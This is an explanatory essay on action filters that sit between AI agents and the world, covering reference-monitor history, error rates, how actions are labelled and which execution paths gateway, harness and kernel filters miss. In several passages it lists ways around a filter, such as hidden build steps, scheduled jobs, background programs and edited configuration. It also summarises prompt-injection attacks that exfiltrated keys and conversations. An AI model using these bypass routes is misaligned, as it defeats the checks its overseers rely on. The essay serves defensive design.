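# What an Action Filter Between an AI Agent and the World Cannot See

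## What is an action filter, and what does it promise?

An action filter is a checkpoint between an AI agent and the world. It inspects each action the agent proposes, then allows, blocks or changes it before it takes effect. Some writers call it a gate. Companies place filters around agents that handle files, money and correspondence, where a bad action may be hard to undo. Filters are attractive because they are supposed to stop bad actions even if the agent is not trustworthy.

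Here, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal by taking actions as well as by answering questions. The model produces only text. A program around it, the harness, passes it inputs and carries out the actions it writes down. The model writes each action as a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. For example, it might call a function that sends email, with the recipient and the message as arguments. The agent's interface is the set of actions that its designers gave it and expect it to use. In *Agentao*, Jin and Jiao (2026) describe a harness in which the host program authorises the actions that the model proposes, but they claim no formal safety guarantee.

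An AI office assistant at a small firm, for example, can read files, send email, make payments and run commands on the firm's computer. A manager asks it to settle the month's invoices. The model reads them and writes a tool call to pay a supplier £480. No money has moved yet. The harness passes the call to the filter, and the filter's verdict determines what happens next.

### The verdict

The filter is a function F(h, a), where the history h is the sequence of actions that have taken effect so far and a is the proposed action.

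F(h, a) ∈ {allow, block, replace with a′, ask a person}

If the verdict is "allow", the harness carries out a, which becomes part of the history. If it is "block", the world and the history stay unchanged. If it is "replace", the harness carries out a different action a′ instead, such as the same payment with a reference number added. If it is "ask", the action is on hold until a person chooses one of the other verdicts.

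Working software follows this pattern closely. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks*, a guide for developers who build agents on the company's Claude models, lists the decisions that a check can return before a tool runs: allow, deny, ask, or defer, which ends the agent's turn so that the call can resume later. The check can also rewrite the call's arguments, and in one example it redirects every file the agent writes into a separate directory. If several checks apply to one call, a single denial blocks it even if the others approve. A check that returns no decision does not approve the call, according to the feature's reference pages, and the ordinary permission rules then apply. Anthropic also describes the pattern matching that selects which commands a check examines as "best-effort", and recommends the permission system to developers who need a firm prohibition.

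The history belongs in the function because the same action can be harmless at one moment and harmful at another. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) gives an example in which an agent uploads a public status report to an outside website, copies a confidential inventory into the report, and then runs the identical upload command again. A filter should allow the first upload and refuse the second, but a filter that reads only the command cannot tell them apart. The paper's system, also called Tether, attaches a sensitivity label to each file and carries the label along when data moves between files, so the report is no longer labeled public by the second upload.

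Few filters need to store the whole history, because a running summary is often enough. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines a monitor as something that holds a state, consults it when the agent makes a request or reads untrusted material, and updates it as the agent works. In the paper's example, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use, and reading something untrusted removes certain tools from the set. Under that rule, an office assistant could lose the ability to make payments when it opens a stranger's email, even if the email is harmless.

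Filters differ mostly in how they reach the verdict. The simplest kind uses a fixed allowlist and refuses any action, recipient or folder that is not on it. A rule engine applies written conditions, such as a limit on payments. Taneja and Weber (2026) describe one in unusual detail in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, and disclose that they are evaluating a product their own company sells. Their engine sorts every command into one of 33 classes of consequence. A command that fits several classes goes into the most severe one, and a command that fits none goes into a generic class. The sorting depends only on the command, so an auditor can repeat it exactly, but it would also put both uploads in the Tether example into the same class.

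A learned classifier uses a trained model instead of written conditions, often a second language model that judges the proposed action. Sistla and colleagues grant that such a judge can assess the broad intent behind a command, but they object that its verdicts are probabilistic and that it is open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in the material a model reads in order to steer it. A human approver can bring knowledge that no rule contains, but reviewing actions takes attention. When Taneja and Weber had an agent install 53 "skills" (packages of instructions for agents), their filter held or blocked 170 commands, about three per skill, and they warn that people switch off a control that constantly interrupts them. Robotics and reinforcement learning (the training of systems by trial and reward) use a related filter called a shield, which typically replaces an unsafe action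 with a safe one.

### Where the idea comes from

The action filter has its origins in the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that the hard case was a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine who can write and run programs on it. A barrier around the system doesn't stop this person, who is already inside. The same description fits an agent with a login and a command line fairly well, and agent-security papers from 2026 still cite Anderson's report.

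Anderson's answer was the reference monitor. It checks every reference a program makes to another program, to data or to a device against a list of the references the user is allowed to make. You can think of the list as a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson set three conditions for any mechanism that implements a reference monitor, and held that a mechanism that fails any of them cannot be considered secure.

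The first condition is that the check always runs, with no way around it and no exemptions. Anderson reasoned that if the check is off for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other conditions themselves. An office assistant whose filter covers email and payments but skips "routine" commands fails this condition, unless somebody can vouch for everything a routine command might do.

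The mechanism must also be tamper-proof, which rules out any filter whose code, settings or list of permissions the agent can edit. A filter kept in a configuration file on the machine where the assistant runs commands is hard to protect, because those commands may be able to change the file.

Finally, the mechanism must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson required this because otherwise nobody can know whether the other requirements hold. Read strictly, this condition excludes a large language model as the judge, since no one can yet examine all of its behaviour. It is demanding even for systems with mathematical proofs. Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's policy rules in a language that allows formal verification, but their guarantees still depend on the soundness of the operating-system kernel, the tracing layer, the file-system driver, the network proxy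 and the procedure for inferring what a command did.

Anderson worked through one failure, the GCOS III operating system on a Honeywell computer. The hardware acted as a kind of reference monitor by keeping each user's program within its own area of memory. But to read or write anything outside that area, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyze completely. On tampering, Anderson thought it enough to mention how many attempts to break into the system had succeeded.

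Some present-day filters do no better. Taneja and Weber grade their own product against the three conditions. They claim that it meets the first, part of the second, and the third only for a program that matches the surface form of commands. The first claim seems generous, because they concede in the same paper that an agent with access to the machine could edit the configuration that installs the filter, or call a tool by a route the filter does not cover.

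The first condition is usually called complete mediation, a name that dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They wrote that the check must also hold during start-up, recovery and maintenance, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. Designers should also be cautious about reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority behind it may have changed. For example, if the manager told the office assistant that payments to a certain supplier need no further approval, but later withdraws that permission, the filter must stop allowing those payments without approval.

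Saltzer and Schroeder also described protection as an impenetrable wall around the thing of value, with a door in the wall and a guard at the door. An action filter is like the guard, and much of what people expect from it depends on the wall, which has to be built separately. They warned that focusing on protection mechanisms, especially those that are logically impossible to defeat, can lead to false confidence in the system as a whole.

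An action filter guarantees that no action that breaks its policy takes effect, provided that every action passes through the filter, the agent cannot alter it, and it applies the policy correctly. The policy defines which sequences of actions are allowed, and someone has to write it. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such policies, aims to stop forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately, but acknowledges that the monitor cannot enforce a rule that was left out of the policy. The monitor also cannot correct bad information. If a trusted address book has been compromised and contains a false address, the monitor will apply its rule correctly and approve the wrong recipient.

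### Misses and false blocks

A filter can make two kinds of error. A miss, or false negative, is a harmful action that the filter was shown and allowed. A false block, or false positive, is a harmless action that it stopped. Suppose the office assistant proposes 1,000 actions in a month, 20 of them harmful, and the filter makes 3 misses and 10 false blocks.

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
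| Harmful | 3 (misses) | 17 | 20 |
| Harmless | 970 | 10 (false blocks) | 980 |
| Total | 973 | 27 | 1,000 |

These figures support very different descriptions of the same filter. It gave the right verdict 98.7% of the time, but a filter that allowed everything would score 98%. It let through 15% of the harmful actions. It blocked only about 1% of the harmless ones, yet 10 of its 27 blocks, more than a third, were mistakes. A manager who looks into each block will soon lose confidence in the filter. The share of mistaken blocks is high because harmful actions are rare, so even a small error rate on the harmless majority produces many errors.

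Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that people notice a wrong refusal quickly, because someone wanted the thing refused, but may not notice a wrong permission in normal use. They concluded that a system should refuse by default and grant access only for a stated reason. A firm that counts complaints about its filter will learn a lot about the 10 false blocks but perhaps nothing about the 3 misses.

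Better tuning cannot remove both errors. *Kairos* (2026), a design for filtering at the boundary of the whole system, argues that the right verdict often depends on where a piece of data came from, which a monitor can only estimate, and on intentions that it cannot specify in advance. A filter that can only allow or block must then lean towards blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks. What counts as a false block also depends partly on policy, because one firm may use a filter to pause the same ordinary commands that another wants to run without interruption. Taneja and Weber checked 50 of the commands that their filter had held for review and found 49 correctly classified, but they decline to give a single false-positive rate.

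A filter's published rates depend on which runs are counted. Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks and report that it stopped every attack in scope, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. A run was in scope if Tether could trace all of the agent's actions. This excludes runs that involve background programs or databases, which Tether can block entirely but cannot follow in detail. Attacks that break no rule about files, networks or privileges are also out of scope. The result is strong for the runs it covers, but it does not include an estimate of how often an agent in real use would fall outside them.

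### Three ways to fail

The table above has a similar boundary, and harm can get past a filter in three ways that relate to it differently.

An action might never reach the filter. Suppose the office assistant's calendar program sends out invitations by itself, without going through the harness, and one of them carries a confidential note to a client. The filter gives no verdict on that invitation, so it is not counted among the 1,000. *Kairos* makes this criticism of monitors placed where the harness hands out tool calls, which "see only the actions an agent declares".

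A filter may also see an action but lack the information to tell that it is harmful. A request to pay £480 to an account includes the account number and the sum, but not the fact that the account belongs to a fraudster. Commands are even harder to judge, because a short instruction to run a program may cause file changes and network connections that, as Sistla and colleagues note, are hard to predict from the command's text. This kind of harm does appear in the table, as a miss, if somebody later discovers it.

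The remaining possibility is that no single action is harmful by itself. The assistant reads the salary file to answer a question about payroll, later drafts a summary of the firm's costs, and then emails the summary to a client. A reviewer who judged each step separately could mark all three harmless, and the table would record three correct verdicts even though salary data had leaked. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that planted instructions can lead an agent into a harmful series of individually ordinary tool calls, while the defences in practical use mostly apply rules to one call or one prompt at a time. A filter that keeps a history can catch some of these cases, as Tether's labels do. In others, the history gives little evidence of harm. Taneja and Weber give the example of an agent that can reach much more private data than its job calls for.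 Each of its actions may be reasonable, and the excess lies only in the setup as a whole.

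## What counts as one action?

The function F(h, a) takes one proposed action as input. Before a filter can compute it, someone has to decide where one action ends and the next begins, and which kinds of action the policy can mention. The office assistant's filter can have a rule about payments only if its designers listed "payment" as a type of action and gave the filter a way to recognise one. Any such list lets the filter detect only some of the differences between actions.

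### One movement, several descriptions

Philosophers debated how to count actions long before programmers had to. In *Intention* (1957), G. E. M. Anscombe described a man who moves his arm up and down on a pump handle. By doing so he operates the pump, refills a house's water supply and poisons the people who live there, because the water is contaminated. Anscombe asked whether he performs four actions or one. *Actions and Other Events* (Pfeifer, 1989) quotes her answer, which was that he performs one action with four descriptions. She added the words "in these circumstances" to each step from one description to the next. Someone who watched only the man's arm could not distinguish the poisoning from ordinary pumping.

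Davidson defends the same answer in "Agency" (1971; reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) with the case of a queen who pours poison into a king's ear. Once she has moved her hand, she has nothing left to do. Davidson concludes that her killing the king is the same event as her moving her hand, and that the later consequences give us new descriptions of it but no new actions. He writes, "We never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature." He later added a note that this sentence is misleading out of context, since moving the earth sounds like more than moving one's body. Similarly, an AI agent only writes text, and the harness and the computers behind it do the rest.

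Joel Feinberg coined the term "accordion effect" for the way we can stretch or squeeze an account of what someone did. If Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies, we can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. Davidson objected that Feinberg's talk of stretching an action confuses the event with its description. Fockner (2013), in *What is the accordion effect?*, doubts that Feinberg meant it that way, and argues that the two philosophers worked in opposite directions. Davidson starts from a movement and adds consequences, while Feinberg starts from a sentence such as "Peter killed Paul" and looks for the causal claim it contains. Feinberg's version also needs a suitable verb. English has "kill" for causing a death, but no verb for causing another driver to have an accident by running a stop light. A filter's policy is limited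 more strictly, because it can forbid only what its list of types can name.

Alvin Goldman rejected the one-action answer. A person turns on a light by flipping a switch, but does not flip the switch by turning on the light. Goldman argued that if these were the same act, the relation could not run in only one direction. Pfeifer calls the two camps "unifiers" and "multipliers". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action*, some other philosophers identify the action with the whole process from the hand to the light, and others with the attempt that comes before the movement.

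All these parties can agree about what happened at the pump, so settling their dispute would give a filter no new information, but it would affect how to write the policy. If the unifiers are right, a single event can fit both an allowed description and a forbidden one, and the policy needs a rule about which prevails. Taneja and Weber's engine has such a rule, since it assigns a command that fits several classes to the most severe. If the multipliers are right, one tool call can involve several acts, and the filter has to judge them all. On both views, the practical difficulty is that the filter receives one description, usually the one closest to the movement of the arm, while the rules people care about ("don't poison anyone", "don't destroy our records") use descriptions that depend on the circumstances.

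### Four ways to delete a table

Suppose the firm keeps its invoices in a database table, and the policy forbids the office assistant to delete the table. The assistant could send the deletion statement straight to the database. It could run a shell command (a line of text that the operating system's command program carries out) that starts a database program and passes it the statement. It could run a build target (a named job in a project's build file) that is called "tidy" and includes a step that deletes the table. Or it could add the deletion to a file of maintenance instructions that a scheduled job reads every night.

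| Route | In the tool call | In the operating system | At the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct query | The deletion statement | Data sent over a connection | A deletion, from the assistant |
| Shell command | A line of text with the statement inside it | A new program and a connection | A deletion, from the assistant |
| Build target | "Run tidy" | The build tool, the programs it starts, and a connection | A deletion, from the assistant |
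| Edited file | A change to one line of text | A file write now and, hours later, a connection opened by the nightly job | A deletion, from the nightly job |

A filter that reads tool calls can stop the direct query with a simple rule, and it can stop the shell command if it inspects the command's text. The other two tool calls contain no deletion, so the filter would have to open the build file or check what the nightly job does with the edited line.

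Some systems deal with part of this by translating every call into a common vocabulary. *VIGIL* (2026) notes that an agent can read a file with a shell command, with a file-reading tool, or as part of a larger request. Its system turns all three into one typed event with an action, named arguments, a status and a limited record of the output. One rule could then cover both the direct query and the shell command, but the translation would not obviously help with "run tidy". VIGIL treats a condition as false if it tests an argument missing from the event, so a rule prohibiting calls that name the invoices table would not apply to a call that names no table.

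All four routes end in the same statement at the database, so one check there would catch them all. But that check would have little information about where the statement came from. In the last row, it comes from the nightly job, which may be allowed to delete old tables, and nothing in the statement links it to the assistant. A database check also doesn't cover email or payments. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) states in a survey of such systems that the enforcement boundary determines which operations are visible and which effects the system can block.

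The designers also have to choose how much activity counts as one action. If the unit is the system call, a single request from a program to the operating system, one command may produce thousands of units, too many for a person to approve. If the unit is the whole task, "settle the month's invoices" gets one verdict before anyone knows what it will involve. Most filters for agents use the tool call, and the automatic mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, treats a whole chain of commands as one action. The choice matters most for rules that limit the number of actions. A limit of ten deletions a day permits a single statement that deletes 10,000 rows. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of a daily cap on the total that an assistant may transfer to any one recipient, which avoids this problem because splitting or merging the payments does not change their sum.

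### When two events share a label

The difficulty has a simple formal version. Let E be the set of concrete events that can happen on the computer, and let Σ be the policy's finite list of action types. The designers supply a map α from E to Σ that gives every event a label. If the verdict depends only on the history and the label, then for any history h and any two events e₁ and e₂:

α(e₁) = α(e₂) implies F(h, α(e₁)) = F(h, α(e₂))

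If e₁ is harmful and e₂ is harmless, the filter is wrong about one of them. A more capable judge would not fix this, because its input would be the same for both.

Suppose the assistant runs 200 build targets in a month, 4 of them harmful, and the filter receives only the label "run build target". It can allow them all, block them all, or block each one with some probability p. On average it then makes 4(1 − p) misses and 196p false blocks, so there are 49 false blocks for every miss avoided, whatever p the firm chooses.

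Labels can include details that help distinguish actions. In Ray's model, an action is a type from a finite list plus data, such as the recipient and amount of a transfer. But actions that differ only in details the label omits still look identical. The label "run tidy", for example, is the same whichever version of the build file is on the disk. Ray applies a standard result from statistics to show that the available information determines the best trade-off between misses and false blocks that any rule or combination of rules can achieve. Discarding information can never improve that trade-off.

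Ray also built a test in which the action alone doesn't show whether it was authorised. It uses 123 task plans from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. For each plan, he made two cases with the same final action and the same instruction, which differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from the untrusted output of a tool. A judge that sees only the action must score 50%, which is chance. When Ray supplied the context, a model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised case as more suspicious in 96.7% of pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 56.1% and one with half a billion in 50%. Context can therefore help a lot if the judge is able to use it. The test is easier than a real run, though, because the prompt states the instruction's source openly and the judge doesn't have to work it out.

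A wrong label has already left a product open to attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, among others, analyses an attack on Claude Code. The tool required human approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but it allowed a common network diagnostic command without approval. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and then run that command, which sent the keys out as a by-product of its normal operation. The command was on the allowlist as a harmless diagnostic, although it could also transmit secrets.

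### The semantic gap

People who monitor computer systems speak of a semantic gap between the events a monitor records and what those events mean to the system's users. An operating system can record that a program opened a connection and sent 60 bytes, but the manager's rule is about invoices. Moving the filter closer to the machine makes it harder to avoid but usually widens this gap.

*ActPlane* (2026) describes the gap between the rules people state and the actions a filter must check. People state rules in loose natural language, such as "run tests before commit", but a filter has to enforce them on concrete system actions without knowing which command counts as running the tests in a given project. ActPlane lets the agent write the concrete rule, because the agent has already read the project, and lets the operating system enforce it. Enforcement at that level also covers programs that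 a command starts indirectly, so it would at least register what "tidy" starts.

The weak point of this design is the translator. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats the model as an untrusted component and leaves the policy to an authorised user, administrator or developer. ActPlane only partly contradicts this, since constraints such as "never expose API keys" come from a higher authority and the agent only fills in the particulars. But the agent can make a rule ineffective by filling them in wrongly. If it decides that "customer records" means a folder that no longer holds any, the operating system will protect the folder and leave the records exposed. The position paper acknowledges that checking whether a policy captures what the user meant remains an open research problem.

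*AIRGuard* (2026) tries to make the label itself more informative. Its system converts each tool call into a record with a capability from a fixed vocabulary, a target, an expected effect, and the resource that most directly led the agent to propose the action. The expected effect is the hardest entry to fill in. For "run tidy", that means working out what the build file will do.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Deleting a particular database table is one example. For any program P that has no access to the database, we can write a program Q that runs P to the end and then deletes the table. Q deletes the table if and only if P eventually stops. If a filter could always tell whether a program will delete the table, its result for Q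 would therefore show whether P stops. The filter could then be used to solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing had shown in 1936 to be impossible for any algorithm.

Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but many programs, including most build files, are short and plain enough to analyse. Because real computers have finite memory, a filter could in principle work out what any program will do, though this would often take an impractical amount of computation. A filter may also accept only the programs it can prove harmless. Designers can often avoid predicting this at all by limiting what a program is permitted to do. A program without permission to reach the database cannot delete the table, whatever its code contains.

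### Between the check and the execution

Even if a filter reads the build file correctly, the command it approves may do something different by the time the harness runs it. Suppose the filter opens the file at 10:00, finds that "tidy" only removes temporary files, and asks the manager to confirm. She approves at 10:20, but in the meantime the assistant or a colleague has changed "tidy" so that it deletes the table. The tool call still reads "run tidy", which matches the approval exactly, so the harness runs it.

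Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. It opens whenever a tool call refers to something by a name that can come to refer to something else. This can happen with almost no delay, because the command program replaces certain names with their current values before it runs a line, and the filter may have read the line without making the same replacements. Saltzer and Schroeder cautioned about reusing an old check because the authority might have changed, whereas here the object changes while the authority stays the same.

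One remedy is to tie the approval to the exact contents of the file, so that any edit cancels it. Another is to leave no time between the decision and the effect. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed specification for high-risk actions by AI systems, adopts from earlier work the idea of checking at the protected transition itself, and credits another system with coupling the decision to its effect. A check at the database immediately before the deletion would meet this standard for the first three ways of deleting the table. The edited file is harder to handle because the harmful step comes hours later in a different program. That program needs its own check, however tightly the filter's verdict is coupled to the file write.

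### Reading, remembering, delegating and doing nothing

Reading can expose an agent to secrets and planted instructions, even though it seems to leave the world unchanged and a designer might exempt it to save effort. The action boundary in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* includes reading because it covers every interface through which an agent accesses or affects protected resources. Reading can also send information out, since a program has to send a request to fetch a web page or an image, and the request can contain information.

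Both problems appear in an attack on ChatGPT's Mac application that the same paper analyses. The application had a memory feature that kept a user's preferences between conversations. Text in an untrusted document or website caused it to store malicious instructions there, and from then on it sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose address contained the data. A filter that treated the memory as private to the agent would have had no reason to inspect the initial write. Writing to memory is like editing the maintenance file, except that the agent itself later reads what was written. The paper therefore counts updates to persistent state as actions.

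Delegation makes it harder to say what an agent did. Davidson raised the same problem with a case in which Jones intentionally causes Smith to shoot Clifford intentionally. He writes that we would not say Jones shot Clifford, and that we may or may not say Jones killed him. When the office assistant asks a second agent to "clear out the old tables", its filter can label this as a message, which is accurate but nearly useless, or as a deletion, which may be false because the second agent might refuse or choose different tables. If the second agent has its own filter, that filter will inspect the deletion, but it may have no record of what the first agent had read or who had asked for the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions one system, SEAgent, that tries to reconnect such steps by matching patterns in a graph of the interactions between agents.

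Doing nothing produces no tool call, so when an assistant lets a payment deadline pass, its filter has nothing to check, although omissions can do harm. A filter also imposes inaction when it blocks an action. Ray represents a block as a "no-op", an empty action with no external effect, and on that basis blocking is always safe for the kind of rule he studies. He acknowledges that this leaves out delay, retries and changes to the agent's memory, among other things. The assumption that a block has no external effect is weakest in the middle of a job. If the assistant has closed one bank mandate and the filter blocks the opening of its replacement, the firm cannot pay anyone.

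### Refusing whatever the filter cannot classify

A filter without a perfect list can still allow only the actions it recognises as harmless, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. This blocks unfamiliar actions. It is also compatible with Rice's theorem, since a filter that refuses every program it cannot prove harmless does not have to decide the difficult cases correctly.

But the reply works only if the filter can tell when it has failed to classify an action. "Run tidy" fits the type "run build target", so if the firm allows build targets, a filter that refuses by default will still allow it. The diagnostic command in the Claude Code attack was also on the list of approved commands. Refusing by default stops actions that have no label, but not those with a misleading one. To stop those too, the firm would have to refuse every type that might contain a harmful event, which for an agent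 with a command line means refusing commands in general.

Ray's experiments give some idea of how many harmless instructions a filter would block in order to limit its misses. In one of them, 23 judges rated 132 short instructions, 35 of which were malicious, and Ray set each judge's threshold by a statistical method that guarantees a limit on the expected rate of misses. With the limit at 5%, every judge had to block everything. The small sample is enough to explain this, because each calibration run used only 17 or 18 malicious examples and the standard method adds one assumed miss, which alone puts the rate above 5%. With the limit at 10%, Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the harmless ones. The judges saw these instructions without context, and a judge with more information might do considerably better.

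Ray also ran an agent with filters, for 949 episodes under each condition. The stricter filter stopped 78% of the agent's calls. Compared with no filter, it cut successful attacks from 4.7% of episodes to 0.4%, but it also cut task completion from 25.4% to 18.0%. A lighter filter stopped 12% of calls and left task completion almost unchanged at 24.3%, but attacks still succeeded in 3.2% of episodes, which was not a statistically significant improvement. The agent was a small model that failed most of its tasks even without a filter, and task completion could fall further with a more capable one.

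The burden also depends on who deals with a refusal. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model writes a policy for each task before the agent starts, using only the user's request and the tools' documentation. The system carries out a call only if the policy allows it. It returns a refused call to the agent for correction, on the grounds that passing it to the user would shift the burden of enforcement to a person. This spares the manager many interruptions, but the agent can finish the job only if the policy allows another way to do it.

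A firm can make refusals less disruptive by giving the agent fewer and narrower tools. An assistant that can pay listed suppliers and send email, but has no command line, proposes few actions that are hard to classify, so its filter can refuse those without blocking much work. But the same assistant could not repair the build file or investigate why the nightly job had failed, and firms often give agents a command line for such work.

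## Which of an agent's actions never reach the filter?

An agent with a command line can start programs that act without further tool calls. If the office assistant runs a script that emails 200 customers, a filter that reads tool calls receives one request to run a script and none of the 200 emails. An action path is a route by which an agent's decision becomes an effect. A filter can check only what passes through it, so its value depends on how many of the agent's action paths it covers.

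Complete mediation requires every path to protected resources to pass through the filter. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) examined how close existing products come to this. They listed 15 action paths and worked out which ones a filter could check from each of eight placements. They then ran a set of test actions and compared what the filters recorded with what the computer did.

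### Fifteen paths

Many agents get some of their tools from tool servers, separate programs that carry out requests from the harness. The harness can reach a tool server over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, or through a channel inside the same machine. A filter on the HTTP connection is usually called a gateway. A filter can also sit in the harness, at the point where it starts to carry out a tool call. The deepest place to put a filter is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs must go through to open a file, use the network or start another program.

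The table shows which paths each placement should check, according to Toyoda and colleagues. "Depends" means the answer varies with how the firm set up its system.

| Action path | Gateway alone | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool runs inside the harness and changes only its memory | No | Yes | No |
| The harness itself opens a file or a connection | No | No | Yes |
| The harness starts another program | No | Yes | Yes |
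| The harness or a program it started connects directly to the network | No | No | Yes |
| The agent's code asks a helper program on the same machine to act | No | No | Yes |
| The harness calls a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The harness calls a tool server that it runs as its own child program | No | Yes | Yes |
| The harness calls a tool server through another local channel | No | Yes | Yes |
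| A tool calls a tool server by itself | Depends | No | Yes |
| The agent delegates to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| The harness hands a job to a scheduler | No | No | Depends |
| A program keeps running after the tool call has finished | No | No | Yes |
| The harness acts on the model's text without a tool call | No | No | Yes |
| The harness sends a tool server some other kind of request | Depends | No | Yes |
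| A tool server sends a request back to the harness | No | No | Yes |

A gateway alone is certain to check only one path, a filter in the harness checks five, and a filter in the kernel could check 13. The kernel filter misses tools that work entirely in the harness's memory, because they make no system calls. These tools have no outside effect by themselves, so missing them matters less than the number of missed paths might suggest.

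Five paths bypass a filter placed anywhere except the kernel. One is a scheduled job, like the nightly maintenance job that deleted the invoices table in an earlier example. Another is a program that keeps running after its tool call returns. The office assistant might start a program to synchronise the firm's files, with the call returning within a second and the program copying files for hours. A filter in the harness approves the start but checks nothing the program does later. The other three are operations that the harness performs itself, requests to a helper program on the same machine, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

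The count of five depends on how one classifies the paths. Toyoda and colleagues treat a file that the harness opens itself as invisible to a filter in the harness, and give Claude Code's tools for reading and writing files as an example. But Anthropic's hooks can inspect and rewrite a call to such a tool before it runs. In Claude Code, then, the filter checks the call but not the file operation that follows. A firm that uses the table should test its own harness before concluding that file access goes unchecked.

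The list may also be incomplete. Toyoda and colleagues drew it up with two AI models, GLM-5.3 and ChatGPT 6.1-Sol. The researchers and the models each proposed a list, reviewed the others, and then agreed on one. This is a reasonable way to find routes that one person would forget, but it doesn't prove that there are only 15.

### Eight placements

One of the eight placements is the baseline, an agent with no filter. Three others use a gateway. The gateway can stand alone, or the firm can also block the agent's direct network connections. In the most thorough version, the firm also sends local tool servers' traffic through the gateway, which raises the number of paths the gateway checks from one to three.

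In three more placements, the filter is in the harness. It can be the harness's own permission system, that system with a gateway in front, or a separate policy engine. The last placement is the kernel.

Adding a gateway to a harness filter gives the firm a second check on calls to tool servers over HTTP. The harness filter already checks those calls, so the gateway adds no new paths to those the system is certain to check. The five paths that escape every filter outside the kernel would still escape if a firm combined several of those filters.

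Most products use the narrower placements. When Toyoda and colleagues sorted existing products, gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel filter they found to test. This is unsurprising, since a gateway needs no changes to the agent's machine, while a kernel filter has to be installed there and work with its particular kernel. ActPlane failed to load on two of the three kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues mention trying.

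### What the filters checked in practice

Toyoda and colleagues took their measurements with a workload of 15 actions, which do not correspond one-to-one to the 15 paths. Seven were calls to tool servers, and the other eight were direct network connections, program starts, file writes and attempts to read credentials. A test program replayed the actions through a real harness called Pi without using a language model, so every run contained the same actions.

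Toyoda and colleagues checked the filter's log against a separate sensor's record of kernel activity. If a filter reported blocking an action, they looked in the kernel record for signs that the action had happened anyway. Before each run, the test program attempted something the policy forbade, and the run went ahead only if the filter refused it and logged the refusal. Without this step, a filter that had not finished starting up would look like one with poor coverage.

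The results fell into three categories. An action counted as checked if the filter made a decision about it, and as bypassed if it took effect without one. It counted as prevented if something other than the filter's policy stopped it, such as a rule that blocks all direct connections.

Together, the harness's permission system and a Microsoft gateway checked all seven tool calls. The other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run. These included program starts, which the table lists as checked by a filter in the harness. This is probably because the table entry covers only programs started through a tool call, and the workload's programs started another way.

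The kernel run had the same totals but covered almost the opposite actions. ActPlane checked seven actions, allowing six and stopping one. The eight it missed were all seven tool calls and a type of network message that ActPlane is known not to cover. A kernel filter checks operations at points called hooks, and an operation without a hook goes unchecked. The 13 paths in the table are therefore an upper limit for the placement, and an actual product may cover far fewer.

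The two arrangements missed different actions, so a firm that ran both might have checked 14 of the 15, all but the network message. That estimate assumes that neither filter interferes with the other. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining a filter in the harness with one in the kernel, but they did not measure that combination.

*ActPlane* reports a more favourable test of its own system. The test used 190 recorded sequences of coding work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three filters that worked on tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. All four systems did about equally well when the agent broke the rule directly through a tool call. The difference arose mostly when the violation happened inside a script or behind a command that looked harmless. The tool-call filters caught almost none of the violations behind harmless-looking commands.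 ActPlane also wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, compared with 24 to 28 for the other three.

The two sets of results are compatible because the workloads differed. Coding work consists largely of running commands and changing files, which ActPlane's hooks cover, whereas almost half of the guardscope workload consisted of calls to tool servers. The ActPlane paper also guarantees a check only for events that reach one of its configured hooks. A firm would get much less from ActPlane if its agent worked mainly through tool servers than if it mainly wrote code.

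Toyoda and colleagues chose the workload to exercise particular routes, so its eight unchecked actions out of 15 don't show how often real agents' actions go unchecked. A model at work might use those routes constantly or hardly ever. The workload also covered only four of the 15 paths, so the rest of the table is based on reasoning about the designs. However, a second harness, OpenClaw, gave the same counts as Pi when each used a gateway alone, the only arrangement they tried on both.

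Coverage measures whether the filter checked an action, not whether it judged the action correctly, so a filter that allows everything would score just as well as one with a good policy. The study recorded only one refusal by the kernel filter in the measured run, which is too few to show how well it would stop a determined attacker.

### One file read, seen from three places

A filter placed deeper covers more paths but gets less information about each action. Toyoda and colleagues illustrate this with a request to read /data/r.txt.

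| Placement | Information about the read |
|---|---|
| Gateway | The tool's name, "read_file", the file's path, and the headers of the message |
| Harness | The tool's name, the file's path, and the point in the conversation |
| Kernel | That one program, started by another, opened the file at that path |

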